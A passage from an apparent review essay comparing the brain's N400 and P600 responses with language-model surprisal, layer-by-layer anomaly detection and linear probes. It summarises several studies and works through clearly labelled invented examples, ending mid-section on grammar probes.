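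When people judge sentences, much of the P600 is probably a general response to noticing a problem, perhaps with smaller contributions that depend on the kind of error. If so, the contrast between the N400 and the P600 would still distinguish difficulty with a word's meaning from recognition that something is wrong, but it would be poor evidence for a dedicated grammar detector.

### Replication

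DeLong, Urbach and Kutas (2005), in *Probabilistic word pre-activation during language comprehension inferred from electrical brain activity*, measured the N400 as people read sentences such as "The day was breezy so the boy went outside to fly a kite". The N400 was larger when the noun was less expected, as with "airplane" instead of "kite". It also seemed to be larger at the article "an", which means the same as "a" but does not go with "kite". This suggested that readers predict particular words, including whether they begin with a vowel sound.

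In *Large-scale replication study reveals a limit on probabilistic prediction in language comprehension*, Nieuwland, Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in nine laboratories with 334 people. They found a strong effect at the noun but no convincing effect at the article, although a much smaller one than DeLong and colleagues reported remains possible. The link between predictability and the N400 is therefore well supported, but the replication did not support the more ambitious claim that the N400 reveals graded predictions about the form of the next word.

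### Checks for studies of language models

Researchers who study language models can measure internal activity directly rather than through a skull, but they can still make most of the same mistakes. These disputes suggest several checks for any study that claims to find separate signals for different kinds of error.

- Measure what each layer adds as well as the total. The residual stream is a sum, so a later layer can cancel an earlier one, and a score that does not change at an error may hide two opposite changes.
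- Look at individual sentences and constructions before averaging. An average "grammar signal" could be a blend of one response to "The keys is" and another to "She walk", and match neither.
- Do not treat a correlation between neighbouring layers as evidence of a shared mechanism. Each hidden state contains the previous one plus an addition, so neighbouring layers will be similar whatever they represent.
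- Run the probe at the word before the error. If a probe can already separate faulty sentences from correct ones at that point, it is using a difference in the earlier words.
- Repeat the analysis on the raw hidden states. Suppose an error raises some measure by 3 at one of three layers and by 0 at the others. Subtracting the average across layers turns this into +2, −1 and −1, and creates an apparent opposite response at two layers where nothing happened.
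- Vary the instructions. A signal that appears only when the prompt asks for proofreading may belong to the task.
- Include notable events that are not errors, such as a correct word in capitals, a sudden change of language, or a word that the prompt asks the model to find. If a probe trained on these also picks out grammar errors, the supposed grammar signal may be closer to a P3.
- Fix the analysis in advance, then repeat it with new sentences and other models. Test the subtler claims separately, because a strong effect at "kite" did not guarantee one at "a".

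## Whether a model's surprisal can stand in for both brain responses

Anyone who can see a language model's probabilities can compute a simple error signal, the surprisal of each word:

S(w) = −log₂ p(w | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. When a model splits a word into several tokens, researchers add up the tokens' surprisals. According to surprisal theory, which Hale and Levy developed in the 2000s, the effort of processing a word is proportional to its surprisal. If the N400 and the P600 both measured that effort, a single surprisal value from a model would predict both.

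The table gives invented probabilities for the word after "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing".

| Next word | Probability | Surprisal | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| anecdote | 1/4 | 2 bits | none |
| rumour | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | none |
| anecdotes | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | grammar |
| hearse | 1/1,024 | 10 bits | meaning |

Three of the words have the same surprisal, 10 bits, even though "anecdotes" is ungrammatical, "hearse" is absurd and "rumour" is merely unexpected. In the experiment by Ryskin and colleagues that used such sentences, readers' brains responded differently to the first two kinds of word, with a P600 for the grammar errors and an N400 for the absurd words.

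Real figures are similar but less tidy. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, computed surprisals for that experiment with GPT-2, a 2019 model. In natural-log units, each about 1.44 bits, the averages were 7.5 for grammar errors, 8.7 for absurd words and 5.2 for correct ones.

### How well surprisal predicts the N400

Surprisal works well as a stand-in for the N400 alone. In *Strong Prediction*, Michaelov, Bardolph and colleagues (2024) had people read "On his vacation, he got some much needed", followed by "rest", "relaxation", "sun" or "airlines". People rarely complete the sentence with "relaxation" or "sun", but "relaxation" is related to the expected word, "rest", and related words usually evoke a smaller N400 than unrelated ones. Surprisal from GPT-3, a larger successor to GPT-2, accounted for the N400s on single trials better than cloze probability, plausibility ratings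 or the similarity between each word and its context. Michaelov and colleagues conclude that apparently different effects on the N400 may all be effects of predictability.

Because surprisal is logarithmic, it rises by about 10 bits when probability falls from 1/1,000 to 1/1,000,000, a negligible change in raw probability. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Contextual Probability and N400 Amplitude* compares the two measures using five language models. Surprisal explained variation in the N400 that raw probability did not in every dataset, though in two of them raw probability also explained some that surprisal missed.

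Michaelov and Bergen (2026), in *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time*, tested models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters on nine N400 datasets. After the first 2 billion tokens of training, larger models and models trained on more text fitted the N400 better but reading times worse. So even without considering the P600, surprisal from one model does not track every measure of effort equally well.

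Surprisal does not fully match the N400 either. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2020) ran the sentences from eleven experiments through two recurrent networks, an older kind of language model. Surprisal reproduced most of the differences in the N400, but in "The aunt heard that he had won the lottery", "he" had a higher surprisal than "she" would have had and did not evoke a larger N400. *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400* (2024) uses surprisal together with a network that represents the meaning of the whole sentence. Both a word's surprisal and how much the word changed that representation helped to predict the N400.

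A correlation with surprisal also doesn't show that predictability causes the response. *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* (2026) recommends comparing two statistical models, one with only surprisal and one that adds the experimental condition, such as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical". If adding the condition improves the fit, surprisal does not fully explain the effect.

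### Role reversals and the P600

Surprisal predicts too large an N400 for sentences like "The hearty meal was devouring", which evoke a P600 and little or no N400 in readers. In both of the recurrent networks from 2020, the verb had a higher surprisal in these sentences than in sensible versions, and a higher surprisal still in sentences like "The dusty tabletops were devouring".

GPT-2's surprisal has the opposite problem with "The restaurant owner forgot which waitress the customer had served". The verb form is correct but the roles are reversed, and readers show a P600. Li and Futrell report that GPT-2's average surprisal was 5.49 for reversed sentences and 5.50 for normal ones. A newer model would probably assign higher surprisal to the reversed sentences, but that would predict an N400 that readers do not show.

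Readers of German tend to take Julia as the person greeting in "dass Julia alle grüssen" ("that they all greet Julia"), until the plural verb shows that the others greet her. The verb evokes a larger N400 than in "dass Julia alle grüsst" ("that Julia greets them all"). *Surprisal From Language Models Can Predict ERPs in Processing Predicate-Argument Structures* (2024) reports that surprisal predicts this effect only when combined with a separate preference for treating a noun as the one who acts.

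Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, tested three language models on three German experiments. One was the 2019 experiment in which John opens a menu after entering a restaurant, leaving a restaurant or entering an apartment. Call the average surprisal of "menu" in these stories *a*, *b* and *c*. Krieger and colleagues predicted the voltage at each moment from surprisal:

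voltage = β₀ + β₁S

They fitted β₁ separately at each moment, so it could be negative around 400 milliseconds and positive around 600. This allows surprisal to predict both responses. But the N400 was about the same whether John had entered or left the restaurant, and larger when he had entered the apartment. Surprisal can match that pattern only if a = b < c. After a correction for overlap with the N400, the P600 was larger in both implausible stories, which requires a < b and a < c. No three numbers meet both requirements, so even a better language model's surprisal couldn't match both responses.

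None of the three models captured the difference in the P600, and they differed on the N400. LeoLM, the largest, with 13 billion parameters, gave "menu" a noticeably higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant. That is sensible, but it predicts an N400 effect that did not occur. The smallest model, with 176 million parameters, gave "menu" almost the same surprisal in both restaurant stories. This matched the N400 result, but perhaps only because the model had not learned that people seldom open a menu after leaving.

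In another experiment, people read a story that mentioned a tourist several times, followed by a sentence in which someone dismissed, weighed or signed the tourist. The N400 was the same for all three verbs, but the P600 grew as the sentence became less plausible. In all three models, "tourist" had a higher surprisal after "weighed" and "signed" than after "dismissed", but its surprisal was nearly the same after "weighed" as after "signed".

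In the third experiment's sentences, a lumberjack either sharpened or ate an axe, and the words before "axe" mentioned him either stacking wood or watching a film. Both differences affected the N400, and surprisal from the two larger models tracked it fairly well. Only whether he sharpened or ate the axe affected the P600. Surprisal also depended somewhat on whether he stacked wood, so it predicted a small P600 difference that people didn't show.

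The results seem to conflict with the finding that better models fit the N400 better. The choice of sentences probably explains much of the conflict. A related word is usually also a likely one, so a model that estimates probabilities well will usually predict the N400 well. Krieger and colleagues chose experiments that separated relatedness from probability.

They argue that the P600 is the better measure of how unexpected a word is, because relatedness does not affect it. They also cite studies of ordinary text and jokes in which surprisal predicted the P600. However, Schacht and colleagues found that the P600 also depends on the reader's task. A model given only the sentence would assign the same surprisal whatever the task.

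### Dividing surprisal between the two responses

If one number can't predict both responses, perhaps two parts of it can. Li and Futrell proposed this in *A unified information-theoretic model of EEG signatures of human language processing* (2022), building on the noisy-channel idea that readers correct likely slips. Suppose the reader sees the word *x* and gives a weight q(w) to each word *w* that the writer might have meant, with the weights adding up to 1. In a simplified form that changes only the current word, surprisal divides as follows:

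S(x) = Σ_w q(w) [−log p(w)] + Σ_w q(w) log [p(w) / p(x)]

The first sum, the heuristic surprise, is the average surprisal of the words the writer might have meant. Li and Futrell link it to the N400. The second sum, the discrepancy signal, measures how much more probable those words are than the word on the page, and they link it to the P600. When the two sums are added, the terms containing log p(w) cancel, leaving the ordinary surprisal, −log p(x).

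The 10 bits of surprisal for each odd word in the storyteller sentence can now be split differently. "Anecdote" still has a probability of 1/4. The weights below are again invented.

| Word on the page | Weight on "anecdote" | Weight on the word as written | Heuristic surprise | Discrepancy signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anecdotes | 1 | 0 | 2 bits | 8 bits |
| hearse | 0 | 1 | 10 bits | 0 bits |
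| antidote | 1/2 | 1/2 | 6 bits | 4 bits |

This matches the brain responses, which are mainly a P600 to "anecdotes", an N400 to "hearse" and some of each to "antidote". But the equation holds for any set of weights. An analyst who put all the weight on "anecdote" after reading "hearse" would get 2 and 8 bits for "hearse" too. The information about the kind of error therefore comes from how the analyst chooses the weights.

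In the 2022 version, Li and Futrell hid the critical word and had RoBERTa, a model that fills in blanks, suggest 100 replacements. They gave each replacement a weight proportional to

p(w) × exp(−λ d(w, x))

Here p(w) is RoBERTa's probability for the replacement, and d is the number of letters to insert, delete or change to turn one word into the other. The constant λ controls how much a difference in spelling counts. GPT-2 then supplied the probabilities for the two parts of the surprisal.

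In the recordings by Ryskin and colleagues, heuristic surprise predicted the N400 (t = −6.57) and the discrepancy signal predicted the P600 (t = 3.64). A *t* value is the size of an effect divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction usually count as significant. Ordinary surprisal predicted the N400 nearly as well (t = −5.76) but not the P600 (t = 0.20). Splitting surprisal into these two parts therefore mainly improved the prediction of the P600.

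### The 2024 version

Li and Futrell later changed the account from error correction to depth of processing. A reader first takes in only part of the information in a word, which may be enough to mistake "antidote" for "anecdote", and then processes it more fully. This explains why the N400 comes first. The two parts are now

shallow surprisal = Σ_w q(w) log [q(w) / p(w)]

deep surprisal = S(x) − shallow surprisal

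The invented weights give the same results as before for "anecdotes" and "hearse", but the 10 bits of "antidote" now split into 5 and 5. The 1-bit difference is the reader's uncertainty between two equally weighted words.

The distance d now combines spelling with meaning. To find candidate words, Li and Futrell told GPT-3 that the last word of each sentence was wrong and asked for the intended one, collecting ten answers per sentence. GPT-2 again supplied the probabilities. The table shows some of their averages, in natural-logarithm units, with an example of each kind of sentence.

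| Example | GPT-2 surprisal | Shallow | Deep | Brain response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an amusing anecdote | 5.20 | 0.53 | 0.08 | baseline |
| an amusing anecdotes | 7.53 | 1.05 | 1.79 | P600 |
| an amusing hearse | 8.74 | 4.74 | 0.21 | N400 |
| an amusing antidote | 8.49 | 2.63 | 1.39 | both |
| The hearty meal was devouring | 8.72 | 1.52 | 1.74 | P600 |
| The dusty tabletop was devouring | 9.42 | 4.56 | 0.33 | N400 |

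The split separates cases with similar ordinary surprisal, including the meal and the tabletop. The parts don't add up to GPT-2's surprisal because Li and Futrell first rescaled the candidate words' probabilities to sum to 1.

They also tested the measures on single trials from three experiments, one by Ryskin and colleagues and two by Chow and colleagues on sentences like the one about the waitress.

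| Experiment | Shallow surprisal and N400 | Deep surprisal and P600 | Ordinary surprisal and P600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ryskin and colleagues | t = −7.32 | t = 2.79 | t = −0.54 |
| Chow, role reversals | t = −2.17 | t = 2.14 | t = 1.54 |
| Chow, swapped nouns | t = −2.60 | t = 1.55 | t = 1.15 |

Deep surprisal was a significant predictor of the P600 in two of the three experiments, and ordinary surprisal in none. However, this result depends on how the candidate words are chosen. When Li and Futrell allowed only the original word and the correct one, deep surprisal still predicted the P600 in the recordings by Ryskin and colleagues, but not in the other two experiments. When they drew candidates from words with similar spellings, similar meanings or high probabilities, it predicted the P600 in none of the three. They also chose the λ that gave the best pattern for each experiment, so some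 of the agreement with the brain data comes from tuning.

Words with two errors are a further problem because readers show both brain responses to them, but deep surprisal is low. In "The victims reported the robbery markets", for example, a "to" is missing and "markets" makes no sense. Deep surprisal averaged only 0.55 for such words, compared with 3.81 for words with only a grammar error. Shallow and deep surprisal add up to a word's total surprisal, which was 8.00 for double errors, no higher than the 8.15 for words that were only absurd. Shallow surprisal made up almost all of the total for double errors.

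Li and Futrell also predicted that, at a given level of surprisal, a larger N400 should go with a smaller P600, and they found this in all three experiments. Slow drifts in voltage can produce the same pattern, as they did in the raw recordings of Aurnhammer and colleagues.

### Prediction error and learning

Fitz and Chang (2019), in *Language ERPs reflect learning through prediction error propagation*, propose that the N400 reflects the error in predicting a word and the P600 reflects what the brain learns from it. They model this with backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. After a word appears, the error at the output for each word *v* in the vocabulary is

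e_v = p(v) − y_v

where y_v is 1 for the word that appeared and 0 for every other word. Backpropagation carries this error back through the network to work out how each connection should change. For a connection from unit *j* to unit *i*, the gradient is

g_ij = δ_i × h_j

where δ_i is the error that reaches unit *i* and h_j is the activity of unit *j*. Fitz and Chang add up the absolute gradients in one layer and use the total to predict the P600.

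Two words with the same surprisal can have different gradients. If an error of 0.5 reaches a unit and the incoming activity is 0.2, the gradient is 0.1. If the error is the same but the activity is 0.8, the gradient is 0.4. A word with larger gradients would change the network's knowledge of the language more.

Fitz and Chang's network reproduced many findings about the P600, including that it is larger for errors of agreement and tense, but the network learned only a small artificial language. Frank (2024), in *Neural language model gradients predict event-related brain potentials*, therefore trained a recurrent network on more than 81 million English sentences from the web. He computed the surprisal and total gradient for each word in 205 sentences from novels and compared them with the brain responses of 24 people who read the same sentences.

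Higher surprisal went with a larger N400 and higher gradients with a larger P600, as the theory predicts. The effect of surprisal was also stronger for content words than for function words such as "the", but the effect of the gradient was not. This fits the usual view of the two responses, since most N400 effects come from content words.

The timing of the effects gave less support for two separate responses. When Frank followed the effects moment by moment, the positive voltage associated with high gradients peaked at about 400 milliseconds, not 600. The later measurement may therefore have picked up a smaller N400 that carried over. Words with high gradients also evoked a smaller N400, and words with high surprisal evoked a smaller P600, as one would expect if both measures mainly affected one wave in opposite directions.

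The experiment was not a strong test of the theory's account of errors, because the sentences came from published novels and were unlikely to evoke much of a P600. Li and Futrell used GPT-2 to try the gradient measure on experiments that did contain errors. The measure correctly ordered the P600 sizes for the meal and tabletop sentences and for one comparison of grammar and meaning errors, but it failed on the other experiments.

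### What the calculations leave open about the model

Even a perfect fit to both brain responses would not show that the language model has two error signals. A researcher could divide the surprisal of "anecdotes" or "hearse" into two parts using only GPT-2's next-word probabilities after "an amusing" and a rule for comparing spellings. GPT-2 doesn't have to read either word for this calculation, so the division cannot show how the model responds to reading them.

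In practice, the researchers also add information that GPT-2 may not have. RoBERTa or GPT-3 generates the corrections, and the instructions to GPT-3 state that the last word is wrong. Gradients come from the model's own connections, but computing them requires a backward pass, which a model does not normally run when reading text or answering questions.

To find out whether a model represents the two quantities, researchers would have to probe and ablate its hidden states after it has processed the word.

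Surprisal's failure to separate kinds of error is equally weak evidence that the model does not separate them. LeoLM represents each token with 5,120 numbers at each of its 40 layers, while surprisal is a single number. "Anecdotes" and "hearse" could have the same surprisal but produce very different hidden states.

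## The layers at which different anomalies become detectable

Two errors with the same surprisal could still change a model's hidden states at different layers. For example, a wrong verb ending might change them from an early layer onwards, and an absurd verb only from a later one. In *How is BERT surprised?*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021) looked for such a difference in the 12-layer language models BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet.

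### Measuring how atypical a hidden state is

These models compute word probabilities only after the last layer, so Li and colleagues needed another measure for the layers below it. They ran 1,000 ordinary sentences from the British National Corpus through each model and recorded the hidden states. They then fitted a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution in many dimensions, to the hidden states of each layer. Its mean μ is the centre of the ordinary hidden states, and its covariance matrix Σ describes how much they vary in each direction. The squared distance of a new hidden state h from the centre is

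d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The matrix Σ adjusts the distance for how much hidden states normally vary in each direction. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A state that is 5 above the mean on only the first number has a d² of 0.25, while a state that is 5 above the mean on only the second has a d² of 25 and is far more atypical.

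Each token's score is d²/2 plus a constant, and a sentence's score is the sum over its tokens. Li and colleagues compared anomalous sentences with matched controls, divided the average difference in score by the standard deviation of the differences, and called the result the surprisal gap. Unlike a probe, the Gaussian needs no examples of errors.

They used 12 sets of sentences, many of them from experiments on the N400 and the P600. The table shows the general pattern in RoBERTa.

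| Anomaly | Example | Where the gap appears |
|---|---|---|
| Morphosyntactic (a word in the wrong form) | The cats won't eating the food | from layers 3–4 |
| Semantic (a verb that doesn't suit its subject or object) | The cats won't bake the food | from about layer 9 |
| Commonsense (possible but implausible) | The customer served the waitress | at no layer |

Li and colleagues found this ordering only in RoBERTa. In BERT and XLNet, only the morphosyntactic anomalies produced a gap. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) still cites the ordering as typical of language models.

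Even in RoBERTa, one set of semantic anomalies (such as "The pilot amazed the airplane") produced a gap in the early layers. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that the dividing line may not be between grammar and meaning. The early gap might also come from the verb alone, because the control sentence uses a different verb, "flew", and rare words get high scores in the lower layers wherever they appear.

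The absence of a gap for commonsense anomalies doesn't show that RoBERTa lacks the relevant knowledge. One set of sentence pairs included "Prosecutors accuse defendants of committing a crime" and the same sentence with "sheriffs" in place of "defendants". With the critical word hidden, RoBERTa gave the sensible word a higher probability in 94% of the pairs. The Gaussian scored the implausible sentence as more atypical in only 49%, which is no better than guessing.

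One explanation is that RoBERTa expects "defendants" but its hidden states do not change consistently when it reads "sheriffs". Another is that they do change but stay within the normal range. Suppose ordinary hidden states have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 along some direction, with plausible sentences at +1 and implausible ones at −1. A probe could separate the two groups perfectly, but d² is 1 for both because they are equally far from the mean.

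### Absurd endings in Phi-2

*In Machina N400* (Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou, 2025) tested Phi-2, a 32-layer model that reads from left to right, on 1,520 sentences built from a single template. Half were sensible, such as "The baker near the school bakes bread", and half ended in an absurd word, as in "The baker near the school bakes sunlight". A classifier trained at each layer to tell the two halves apart was reliably better than chance only in layers 18 to 30, and its AUROC peaked at 0.723 in layer 22.

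However, Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou gave the classifier very little information about each layer, only the average of all the numbers in a sentence's hidden states. If an absurd word raises one number by 2 and lowers another by 2, the average stays the same. Adding the median, the variance and two measures of the distribution's shape did not help, but these don't depend on the order of the numbers either.

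Averaging over the whole sentence dilutes the signal further, because Phi-2 processes text from left to right and only the hidden states for the last word and the full stop can differ between the two versions. The classifier's failure in the first 17 layers is therefore weak evidence that those layers contain no sign of the absurdity.

A second measure did differ early on. The participation ratio estimates how many directions the hidden states vary in:

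(Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. The ratio is 10 if the hidden states vary equally in ten directions, and close to 1 if nearly all the variation lies in one direction. In layers 1 to 6 the ratio was higher for the absurd sentences, by up to 1.9. The difference disappeared at layer 12 and was slightly negative after that.

Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou suggest that the model first spreads its activity over more directions and then settles on an interpretation. But the absurd nouns, such as "sunlight" and "gravity", may have been more varied than the sensible ones. Differences between the nouns could also have helped the classifier.

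Zacharopoulos and Kyriakoglou compare the late signal with theories in which readers analyse grammar before meaning. None of their sentences contained a grammar error, so the experiment cannot show whether grammar errors become detectable before or after absurd words in Phi-2. The absurd word always came last in the sentence, so the result may not hold for errors in the middle.

### Grammar and meaning in the same models

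*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) tested errors of grammar and errors of meaning in the base and chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The grammar errors included "The cats annoys Tim". The errors of meaning attributed a property to the wrong thing, as in "A cup adds air to a mixture", where the sensible version has "whisk" instead of "cup". The probes used the full hidden state of the last token.

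For each task, He and colleagues found the first layer at which the probe reached 95% of its best performance. In all six models, this layer generally came later for meaning than for grammar. This is better evidence for the ordering than the RoBERTa result, because it covers several models that read from left to right.

The difference in layers still doesn't establish separate signals, because the errors of meaning were also harder to detect. Suppose a single anomaly signal grows by 0.3 per layer for a blatant error and by 0.1 for a subtle one, and a probe succeeds once the signal reaches 1.2. The blatant error becomes detectable at layer 4 and the subtle one at layer 12, although both produce the same signal. Measuring each task against its own best performance doesn't remove the problem, because performance on blatant errors levels off once it is nearly perfect, while performance on subtle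 ones can keep rising in later layers.

The layer at which an anomaly becomes detectable also depends on the detector. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested whether models know who is supposed to leave in "John promised Mary to leave". It compared a probe with the model's own output step, which normally turns the last hidden state into word scores but also works on earlier ones. In models trained to follow instructions, the probe could read the answer about ten layers earlier than the output step could. This gap is larger than the one between grammar and meaning in RoBERTa, but the paper tested only 48 items and describes the evidence as preliminary.

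Other recent studies are less useful for comparing kinds of error by layer. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes for grammaticality generally work best in the middle layers. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested 25 models but only at the last layer. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) reports that distinctions between degrees of implausibility also emerge at different layers. Nobody seems to have published a layer-by-layer comparison of several kinds of anomaly in a leading 2026 model.

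### Layers compared with the N400 and the P600

*LLMs Electrified* compares the layers of language models with brain recordings using representational similarity analysis. For every pair of items in an experiment, this method measures how much the two hidden states differ at a given layer and how much the two brain responses differ. The two sets of differences correlate if the pairs that differ most in the model also differ most in the brain. Comparing differences avoids having to match particular numbers in a hidden state with particular electrodes.

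The recordings come from a German experiment whose results match those of the lumberjack and axe experiment in *Retrieval (N400) and integration (P600) in expectation-based comprehension* (Aurnhammer, Delogu and colleagues, 2021). The N400 depended on both expectancy and association (how closely the critical word is related to the preceding words), while the P600 depended only on expectancy.

Earlier layers correlated more strongly with association, and deeper layers more strongly with expectancy. The N400 correlated with early, middle and deep layers. The correlations with both the N400 and the P600 continued to rise in the deeper layers.

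A simplified example shows why both should rise. It assumes that association (A) and expectancy (E) are unrelated scores with equal variance, that the N400 reflects A + E, and that the P600 reflects E alone. Without noise, the correlations would be as follows.

| Layer | What it represents | Correlation with the N400 | Correlation with the P600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | A | 0.71 | 0 |
| Middle | 2A + E | 0.95 | 0.45 |
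| Deep | A + E | 1 | 0.71 |

Once a layer represents expectancy, it resembles both responses, because both depend on expectancy. If the deep layer represented expectancy alone, its correlation with the N400 would fall back to 0.71. Instead, its correlation keeps rising, which suggests that deep layers add information about expectancy without losing information about association, as expected in a residual stream.

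The results are consistent with the retrieval–integration account, in which the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning and the P600 reflects fitting it into the sentence. They don't concern different kinds of error, because association and expectancy both involve meaning.

The *LLMs Electrified* results also fit poorly with the RoBERTa results if each layer corresponds to one brain response. Grammar errors typically evoke a P600, which has its closest match in the deeper layers in *LLMs Electrified*, but in RoBERTa these errors become detectable in the early layers. Absurd words typically evoke an N400, which already has a match in the early layers, but in RoBERTa they become detectable late. The models and measures differ, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that grammar and meaning don't divide neatly between early and late layers, in either order.

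### Whether depth can stand for time

Layers run in a fixed order, so depth in a model might correspond to time in the brain. *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally* (2025) gives some support for this. Surprisal calculated from earlier layers best fitted how long people first looked at a word, a response that takes about 200 milliseconds, while surprisal from later layers best fitted their EEG.

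The strongest evidence comes from *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025). Three people listened to ten hours of audiobooks while the researchers recorded the magnetic fields from their brains. For nine layers of each model, the researchers found how long after a word began the recordings best matched the hidden states. Deeper layers matched later, with a correlation between depth and time of 0.99 averaged over nine models.

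That correlation measures how regular the order is, not how much of the brain's activity the model explains or how long the delays are. It would be 1 even if each layer matched the brain just 5 milliseconds after the one before.

How well the layers match the brain's timing also depends on the model and the text. For one version of Llama 3.2, the correlation was 0.93 with 1,000 words of preceding context, but 0.19 and not significant with none. The correlation was also much lower for BERT and RoBERTa, which read the words on both sides at once. RoBERTa's match is among the weakest, which undermines any attempt to treat the order in which anomalies become detectable across its layers as an order in time.

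Other recordings fit the analogy less well. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) used brain scans of people listening to a story in Mandarin, English or French. Different model layers predicted activity in much the same regions, so depth did not correspond to a hierarchy of brain areas. However, the scans measured activity once every two seconds, which is too slow to test the order of responses to a word.

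*Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 models with EEG from people reading English and Chinese. The models' middle-to-high layers matched the N400 best. Brain activity changed continuously during reading, while the models' hidden states often changed in bursts near the final layers.

According to *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026), models whose predictions fit human behaviour well reach them in very different ways across their layers. A given layer in one model, such as layer 9, may therefore have no counterpart in another.

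A more basic difference between models and brains is how information flows. In a model that reads from left to right, attention in layer 5 uses what layer 4 produced for earlier words. A signal that first forms in layer 20 can therefore affect only layers 21 and above, however much text follows, unless it influences a word the model writes, which then becomes new input. The brain doesn't seem to have this limit. In Hagoort's experiment, an error in the middle of a sentence enlarged the N400 to the last word, so even a grammar error that evoked mainly a late response could change an earlier stage of processing at a later word.

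### Kind of error or amount of context

Grammar errors may become detectable in earlier layers than errors of meaning simply because they tend to require less context. Two adjacent words are enough to show that "the keys is" is wrong. To see why a customer serving a waitress is odd, a reader has to work out who did what and know what waitresses do. *Deep LLM layers expose passage-level context in EEG during silent reading* (2026) cites earlier work in which lower layers carried information about words and nearby grammar, while upper layers carried structure that depended on wider context.

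Depth also varies among words that are not errors. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, measured how early or late in the stack a model settles on its prediction of a word. They calculated the word's surprisal from the starting hidden state and after each of the *L* layers, giving s₀ to s_L, and defined its resolution depth as

D = Σ v_i |s_i − s_(i−1)| / Σ |s_i − s_(i−1)|

where v_i = (i − ½)/L is the relative depth of each step. In a model with four layers, a word whose surprisal goes 12, 4, 4, 4, 4 has a depth of 0.125. A word whose surprisal goes 12, 12, 12, 12, 4 has a depth of 0.875, although both end with the same surprisal.

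Riccio and Maturo applied this to ten models and almost 82,000 words that people had read in other experiments. Among equally surprising words, people took slightly longer to read those that resolved late and the words that followed them. The effect was only about 2% as useful as ordinary surprisal for predicting reading times, and it varied widely between collections of texts.

The words predicted only in later layers tended to be short and common, such as "and", "in" and "to". Riccio and Maturo think that nearby words aren't enough to predict them, so the model needs the wider context. If so, the amount of context needed affects the layer at which a word is predicted, even when the text contains no error. But they measured how the model predicts a word before reading it, which doesn't show that context affects the response to an error in the same way.

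Researchers could separate the two explanations by varying the kind of error and the amount of context independently. The table shows where each error should become detectable.

| Error | If the kind of error decides | If the amount of context decides |
|---|---|---|
| The keys is on the table. | early | early |
| The keys that the man in the hall dropped is on the table. | early | late |
| She drank the gravel. | late | early |
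| He left the restaurant. Before long, he opened the menu. | late | late |

Only the second and third sentences distinguish between the explanations, and the existing evidence on such cases is mixed. The anomaly in "The pilot amazed the airplane" can be detected with little context, and it became detectable in RoBERTa's early layers, which favours the context explanation. But the anomaly in "The cats won't bake the food" also needs little context, and anomalies of that kind became detectable in late layers. The number of words involved may matter less than how much knowledge about them is required, since recognising that cats don't bake takes knowledge that spotting the error in "won't eating" does not.

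The sentences would also have to match on surprisal and on how easily a probe detects each error at its best layer.

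## Whether grammar errors and implausible meanings are represented separately

Transfer tests can show whether grammar errors and implausible meanings have separate signals, regardless of which layers the signals appear in. Several recent studies are relevant, and two of them use a simple probe computed from only the averages of two groups of hidden states.

### The difference-of-means probe

Let μ₁ be the average hidden state of a set of correct sentences and μ₀ the average for a set of faulty ones. The probe's direction is the difference between them:

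θ = μ₁ − μ₀

Researchers subtract an overall average from every hidden state, so that zero lies between the groups of correct and incorrect sentences. A new sentence with hidden state x then gets the score θ·x, and the probe classifies it as correct if the score is above zero.

Most other linear probes adjust thousands of weights to separate the training sentences as well as possible, so they can fit small quirks of those sentences. The difference-of-means probe has no weights to adjust, which makes its successes more convincing. However, it can miss a difference that a more flexible probe would find, so its failures are less informative.

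Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers. In an invented set of grammar examples, correct sentences average (2, 1) and ungrammatical ones average (−2, −1), so the direction for grammar is θ = (4, 2). In a set of plausibility examples, all of them grammatical, plausible sentences average (0, 2) and implausible ones average (0, −2), so the direction for plausibility is φ = (0, 4).

The grammar probe gives the average correct sentence a score of 4 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 10 and the average ungrammatical one −10. But it also gives the average plausible sentence 4 × 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 and the average implausible one −4, so it would sort sentences by plausibility too, even though the two directions differ. This could happen if the ungrammatical training sentences also made less sense than the correct ones.

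Researchers can remove the overlap by subtracting from θ its projection onto φ:

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ

In the example, θ·φ is 8 and φ·φ is 16, so the formula subtracts half of φ and leaves θ′ = (4, 0). The new probe scores correct sentences at 8, ungrammatical ones at −8, and both plausible and implausible ones at 0. If the grammar probe had measured only plausibility, θ would have pointed in the same direction as φ, and the subtraction would have left (0, 0), which cannot classify anything.

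Scoring sentences with θ′ gives the same result as removing φ from their hidden states and scoring them with θ. But the model runs unchanged, so this is not an ablation.

### A grammar probe that does poorly on plausibility

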